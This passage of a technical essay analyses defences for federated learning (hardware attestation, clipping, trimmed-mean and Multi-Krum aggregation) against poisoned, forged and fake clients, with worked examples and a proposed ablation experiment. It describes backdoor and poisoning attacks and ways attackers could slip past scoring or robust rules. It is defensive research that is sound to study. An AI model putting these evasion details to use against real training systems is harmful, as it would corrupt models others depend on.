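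| 4. Clip | No update is longer than $C$ | A short update contains a backdoor |
| 5. Aggregate | If at most $k$ admitted clients are malicious, each parameter's change lies within the range of the honest values | The attackers moved it within that range, or there are more than $k$ of them |
| 6. Log | An auditor can check later which updates the server used and how it combined them | The updates were harmful |

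The conclusion from step 4 holds even if every attestation in the round is forged. The conclusion from step 5 depends only on the number of malicious clients, not on how they joined the round.

The server has to compare hashes before it clips, because clipping changes the update and the hash would no longer match. It also has to remove duplicates before it trims, because $k$ limits the number of malicious clients and one device with 20 updates would use up the whole limit.

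The server should set $C$ well above the usual length of honest updates, because a fixed threshold that shortens honest updates removes the robust rule's guarantee. It can use adaptive clipping below that ceiling. Equal weights depart from Federated Averaging, but Rieger and colleagues also chose them, to stop malicious clients from gaining influence by overstating their dataset sizes.

Steps 1, 5 and 6 follow a general scheme by Rizzini and colleagues, in which the server checks each client's evidence, admits the updates that pass, combines them and records every stage. They point out that strong evidence from clients is of little use if the server can still combine the updates incorrectly. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that the server admitted exactly the updates that passed, applied the agreed rule to them and showed everyone the same new model. The log supports all three checks,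 much as the signed records in VerifiableFL do.

A log also helps when a manufacturer announces a flaw in a processor, because the operator can look up which rounds included updates from that processor. But publishing too much of the log can help attackers. Lesaignoux and colleagues keep the server's exclusions secret partly because an attacker who learns which updates were excluded can adjust the next one to fall just inside the limit.

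### An example with ten clients

Suppose that ten clients each send one number, and the server clips at $C = 1.5$ and trims the two lowest and two highest values. Eight clients are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Their mean, 1.05, is the target result. The other two clients are malicious. In the last row of the table, one of the clients that sent 1.0 has also turned malicious.

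| Malicious clients | Plain mean | Clipped mean | Trimmed mean | Clipped, then trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forge attestations and send $-50$ | $-9.16$ | 0.54 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Two train on poisoned data and get 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Two train on poisoned data and get $-1.5$ | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Three forge attestations and send $-50$ | $-14.26$ | 0.29 | $-7.52$ | 0.57 |

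If the two clients in the first row had been unable to forge an attestation, the server would have rejected their updates and computed exactly 1.05. Of the three defences, only attestation can remove an attack without leaving any error. But it gives no protection once an attacker can forge it, and the plain mean is then $-9.16$.

The first and third rows have the same clipped mean. Once the server clips, a forged update can't damage this average more than poisoned data that produce an update at the clipping limit. The approved program determines whether an attacker can find data that make it output $-1.5$. Gradient clipping or range checks on the inputs may prevent this.

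In the second row, the trimmed mean is slightly further from 1.05 than the plain mean is. The malicious clients send the same value as an honest client, so no rule based only on the values can tell them apart. Trimming removes two high honest values and nothing harmful. The error is limited, however: with two malicious clients, the trimmed mean in this example stays between 0.983 and 1.117, whatever they send.

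Clipping changes the trimmed mean only in the last row, where the server has underestimated the number of attackers. Three clients send $-50$, the server trims two of those values, and the third lowers the result to $-7.52$. Clipping before trimming raises it to 0.57, which is poor but still moves the model in the right direction.

A model with a million parameters is harder to protect. An attacker can keep each value in their update within the range of honest updates, as in the second row, but choose the values together so that they build up a backdoor over many rounds.

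### Averaging attested updates, or using them as a reference

The simplest alternative is to average every update that passes attestation, without clipping or robust aggregation, as Zhang and colleagues do in Sentinel. The advantage is that a hospital with unusual patients keeps its full influence, whereas a trimmed mean discards many of its values. The results of Peng and colleagues also favour plain averaging if clients differ greatly and the attested program limits how far poisoned data can move a gradient.

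Averaging without clipping risks a result like the $-9.16$ in the first row. With clipping, two malicious clients in ten can pull the mean down only to 0.54, so a server that prefers averaging should at least clip. Clipping and averaging may be the better choice for a few very different hospitals that train on guarded cloud machines. The case for a robust rule is stronger if they train on their own premises, where a dishonest member has time to extract a key.

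Another option is to use updates from attested clients as a standard for judging the rest, which is attractive when only some devices have hardware that supports attestation. FLTrust is similar, but its server computes the reference update from a clean dataset it holds, and attestation does not show that a client's dataset is clean.

Suppose that only four of the ten clients can attest. Two are honest and send 1.0 and 1.1, and two have trained on poisoned data and each send $-1.5$. The mean of these four is $-0.225$, so the six honest clients without attestation, whose values run from 0.8 to 1.3, all look suspicious when compared with it. This happens because the attackers make up half of the reference group, even though they are only a fifth of all clients in the round. A trimmed mean over all ten clients would still give 0.983.

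Giving attested clients extra weight causes the same problem to a lesser degree. If each of the four attested clients counts double, the two attackers' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 29%. Either policy also gives attackers a reason to buy the approved hardware.

### Fake clients

Attestation does more than restrict what a client can send. It also makes clients harder to invent. In Cao and Gong's *MPAF* attack, the fake clients are emulated phones that have no data and know nothing about the system except the models they receive. The attacker picks a bad model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and each fake client sends

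$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

with $\lambda$ set to a million in most tests. Every fake client pulls in the same direction in every round, so the effects add up instead of cancelling out.

Cao and Gong added 100 fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones. The server used a trimmed mean and was given the exact number of fake clients, but the attack still cut the accuracy of a model trained on shopping records by 32%. With 250 fake clients, the cut was 49%. In a test on clothing images, the server clipped the updates before trimming them. With the best clipping threshold, accuracy under attack was 0.68, compared with 0.85 without an attack or clipping. A lower threshold clipped the honest updates so much that the model learned poorly even without an attack.

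Clipping and robust aggregation can therefore perform poorly together, even when the server knows the number of attackers. Hardware attestation would stop this attack at the first step, because an emulator has no hardware key. A real phone running the approved program could not send $\lambda(w' - w_t)$ directly either.

The attacker then has to pay for a device for each client. To make up 5% of the clients of an app with 100,000 honest users, it needs about 5,300 devices, all of which would have genuine attestations. They would cost about \$5,300 at the roughly \$1 per fake client in *Fake or Compromised*, or about \$132,000 at the \$25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed. This expense is a serious obstacle for a prankster, but perhaps not for a company that wants a popular keyboard to suggest its name first.

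For attestation to make extra clients more expensive for an attacker, the server must also be able to recognise a device it has seen before. Intel's attestation quotes identify the processor. If a phone's attestation contains no lasting identifier, its owner may be able to reinstall the app and register again as a new client, so one phone could count as many clients.

*Fake or Compromised* also describes a hybrid attacker that takes over a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the updates of many fake clients more damaging. Attestation would prevent the attacker from using emulated clients, but the attacker could still change the labels on generated images, load them onto phones it owns, and let the approved program train on them.

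### Choosing the number of values to trim

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum need an upper limit on $f$, the number of malicious clients in a round, and attestation does not provide one. It excludes clients that fail the check, but those that pass may all have poisoned data, so every client passing is no reason to set $f$ to zero.

The operator has to estimate what share $p$ of the clients able to pass attestation is malicious, and then allow for bad luck in the draw. If the server picks $n$ clients at random from a large pool, the probability that more than $k$ of them are malicious is

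$$P(f > k) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table shows the result for 100 clients from a pool that is 5% malicious.

| Values trimmed from each end, $k$ | Rounds with more than $k$ malicious clients (%) | Such rounds in 1,000 | Values left to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 384 | 90 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 80 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 76 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 70 |

A round contains five malicious clients on average, but more than a third of rounds contain more than five, so trimming only five values from each end would let malicious values into the average in those rounds. If the server trims ten from each end, 11 rounds in 1,000 still contain more malicious clients than that, and clipping limits the damage in those rounds. Suppose 11 malicious clients all send $-50$ for some parameter. The server trims ten of these values and averages the remaining one with 79 others.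 That value moves the result by about 0.6 without clipping and by about 0.02 if $C = 1.5$.

Small rounds need proportionally more trimming because the share of malicious clients varies more from round to round. With 20 clients from the same pool, the server has to trim three values from each end, or 15% instead of 10%, and 1.6% of rounds still contain more than three malicious clients.

Underestimating $p$, the malicious share of the pool, does much more harm than an unlucky sample of clients. If the pool is actually 10% malicious, a server that trims ten values from each end receives more than ten malicious values in 42% of rounds. A cautious operator would therefore assume a high $p$ or use the median, which does not require an estimate of $p$.

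When clients drop out, the server should keep the $k$ it calculated for the clients it invited, because malicious clients can make sure that they always reply. If it invites 100 clients with $k = 10$ and only 60 send an update, there may still be ten malicious clients among them, so the server should not reduce $k$ to six to keep the trimmed share constant. It should cancel the round if so few clients reply that trimming $2k$ values would remove most of the total.

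This arithmetic doesn't apply when the same ten hospitals take part in every round, because there is no random draw. Here, $f$ is a judgement about how many hospitals could be dishonest or hacked at the same time. Trimming two values from each end allows for two of the ten.

### Clients without attestation

Many federations will include devices that cannot attest, such as older phones or hospital servers with unsuitable processors. If the server excludes them, it loses their data, and the model may work less well for people with cheap or old phones. But if the server admits them without restrictions, an attacker can bypass attestation by registering emulated phones as devices that cannot attest.

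The server can instead reserve a fixed number of places for clients without attestation. Suppose it draws 90 attested clients and ten without attestation in each round. Fake clients could fill all ten of those places, so the operator should count all ten as malicious when setting $k$. The operator should also allow for about ten attackers among the 90 attested clients. If 5% of the attested pool is malicious, the server will draw more than ten attackers from it in about 0.5% of rounds. With $k = 20$, the server trims 20 values from each end and averages the remaining 60, whereas it could average 80 if every client were attested. All 100 updates still go through the same clipping and aggregation rule with equal weight, so attestation affects only how many clients of each kind are selected.

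This is a lot of trimming to include ten clients. It may be worthwhile if they have data that no other clients have, although a trimmed mean is likely to discard many of their more unusual values.

*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) suggests another solution for old factory equipment: attesting the gateway that connects it to the network. This works if the gateway trains the model, but not if the old equipment does the training and the gateway only passes on the result, because the attestation then doesn't cover the machine that trained the model.

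### The nearest tested combination

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) presents SHeRAA-FL, a framework that uses both attestation and robust aggregation. It trains a model to recognise kinds of internet traffic, such as Netflix or email, from the contents of data packets. The clients are devices such as routers and firewalls. Each has a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements but does not run the training.

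Unlike the procedure above, SHeRAA-FL turns attestation into a score. Before training, each client sends the server hashes of its programs and dataset, along with a small test model trained on its data. The server awards points as follows:

- 15 points if the training program is unmodified,
- 5 points for having the fewest running processes or open network ports in its group,
- 5 points if the attestation program finds no sign of a backdoor in the data,
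- 10 points for the best test model in the group, or 5 for any other model that scores above 60%.

The client with the highest score becomes the local aggregator for its group. It combines the other clients' updates and uses its own as the benchmark for spotting clients whose models fail on particular classes. Clients that score below the median share 20% of the total weight, and the rest share 80%. In the second round, the local aggregator tries six ways of combining the updates, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and keeps the one that gives the most accurate model.

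A client with a modified program can keep participating only if it sends its dataset to the local aggregator, which normally passes it to a trusted client for training. The data stay within the same organisation. This unusual approach allows good data from a device with compromised software to be used, though the data may be poisoned too.

The experiments ran for three rounds with six clients. In the main test, malicious clients gave every training example a wrong label. The table shows the accuracy of the shared model in percent. For the row "Known attackers", Ariffin et al. assumed that the server had already identified the malicious clients and given them a weight of 20%.

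| Method | No attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.4 | 72.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 | 4.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.0 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 14.9 | 3.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 88.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| Known attackers | 90.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| SHeRAA-FL | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 86.4 |

With up to three attackers, SHeRAA-FL did only slightly better than Multi-Krum. But it also withstood an attack by four of the six clients, as the last column shows. No rule that uses only the updates can withstand a malicious majority, so SHeRAA-FL must have used other information, most likely the server's labelled test data. A client that mislabels everything trains a test model that gets almost everything wrong, and the client loses points for that even though its program is genuine. The hardware probably had little to do with this result.

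The trimmed mean was also at a disadvantage. Ariffin et al. set it to trim 10%, which is less than one of the six clients, so it is unclear whether it dropped anything.

A hash of the training program should help more against clients that tamper with their updates. When four clients multiplied their gradients by a negative number, SHeRAA-FL reached 91.2% accuracy, but Krum reached 90.7% without any attestation. When four clients sent models full of zeros, SHeRAA-FL reached 90.3%, compared with 85.3% for the next best method.

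SHeRAA-FL also blocked a backdoor in all five attempts at every number of attackers tested. With four attackers, the backdoor succeeded against the other methods in two to four of five attempts. The test was easy for SHeRAA-FL because each attacker had inserted 20,000 copies of a single fixed pattern into its data, and the attestation program removes repeated records. An attacker who changed a few bytes in each copy would probably get past this check.

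An attested attacker who plans ahead could exploit the scoring system. A client with a well-hidden backdoor can run the genuine program, close its spare network ports and train an accurate test model, since a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact. It could get the highest score in its group and become the local aggregator. It would then combine the other clients' updates, and the global server would check only that it held a valid token.

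The weights can also favor a suspicious client. If one client in six scores below the median and the other five score at or above it, the low-scoring client gets the whole 20%, while each of the others gets 16%.

Ariffin et al. ran all the clients on one computer with a simulated TPM. Training with their framework took about 25% to 28% longer than with the other methods. The framework does not clip updates. Ariffin et al. also did not switch its parts off one at a time, so the results do not show how much each part contributed.

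### A partial test of each layer

Singh and colleagues tested some layers separately. They simulated 100 industrial devices that learn to detect network attacks, with a software TPM attesting each device in every round. Their robust rule uses a method called SHAP to estimate how much each client's model relies on each input feature, then compares the result with a reference. It excludes clients whose scores are more than two standard deviations below the average. They also used adversarial training, in which devices train on deliberately disturbed examples to make the finished model harder to fool.

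With 30% of devices flipping labels, accuracy was as follows:

| Defences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8 |
| Attestation only | 68.1 |
| Adversarial training only | 72.3 |
| Robust aggregation only | 91.4 |
| All three | 93.2 |

Attestation alone improved accuracy by 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Such a small change is expected when clients poison their data but run the approved software, and this is the most direct measurement so far of how little attestation does against them. The last row also includes adversarial training, so it does not show what attestation adds to robust aggregation. Singh and colleagues did not use clipping, and they assumed that nobody could forge a TPM signature.

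One part of the design treats attestation as a sign of good behaviour. Each device has a trust score, which halves if the robust rule excludes its update. A device whose score falls too low is quarantined until it produces five valid attestations in a row. A device with genuine software but poisoned data can always produce valid attestations, so it can return each time it is quarantined.

Singh and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the robust rule and kept their feature scores close to the reference. This attacker lowered accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for one without that constraint, but did so by choosing the model's parameters directly, which attested training code would not allow. Attackers who made small changes over 50 rounds lowered accuracy by 7.3% and mostly escaped detection. When the share of malicious clients rose to 40%, accuracy fell to 78.4%.

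### An experiment to separate the three defences

A decisive experiment would switch attestation, clipping and robust aggregation on and off independently, which gives eight configurations. It would test each configuration without an attack and against four kinds of attacker:

- emulated clients that have no valid attestation and can send any vector,
- clients with forged attestations, which can also send any vector,
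- attested clients that prepare poisoned data once and never change it,
- attested clients that know $C$, $k$ and the robust rule, and search before each round for data that make the genuine program output the most harmful update that will survive both.

The last attacker is the most important and the hardest to build. An implementation could start from the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, who adjusted images until the images produced a chosen gradient, and add a penalty for exceeding the clipping threshold or falling outside the likely range of honest values. The experiment should run this attacker with and without dataset commitments, because a commitment would force it to use the same data in every round.

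Most of the runs would not need special hardware, because the experimenter can simulate a genuine attestation by making the malicious client call the unmodified training function. A smaller test on real TEEs could measure the delay and check whether the client can substitute a different update after training.

The comparison should give attackers equal budgets instead of equal numbers of clients. For an app with 100,000 honest users, \$10,000 buys 10,000 fake clients at \$1 each, or 9% of the total. If attestation forces the attacker to buy phones at \$25 each, the same money buys 400, or 0.4%. A test with a fixed malicious share would not measure this reduction, which may be the main benefit of attestation.

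With three budgets, two levels of heterogeneity and five random seeds, the eight configurations require 1,040 runs, not counting the variants with dataset commitments. Each run should record ordinary accuracy, the backdoor's success rate, and accuracy on the data of the most unusual honest clients, because a robust rule can preserve average accuracy while making the model less accurate for those clients.

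Three comparisons would be especially informative. The first compares adaptive attested clients with an equal number of clients that forge their attestations, when the server clips and trims. If they do equal damage, checking the training code adds nothing to those two defences, and the operator could use a simpler check that each client is a real device. The second compares trimming with and without clipping in rounds that happen to contain more than $k$ attackers. The third keeps attestation and clipping on and compares the trimmed mean with a plain average when clients' data differ widely. This would show whether the robust rule prevents more harm than it causes to the hospital with unusual patients.
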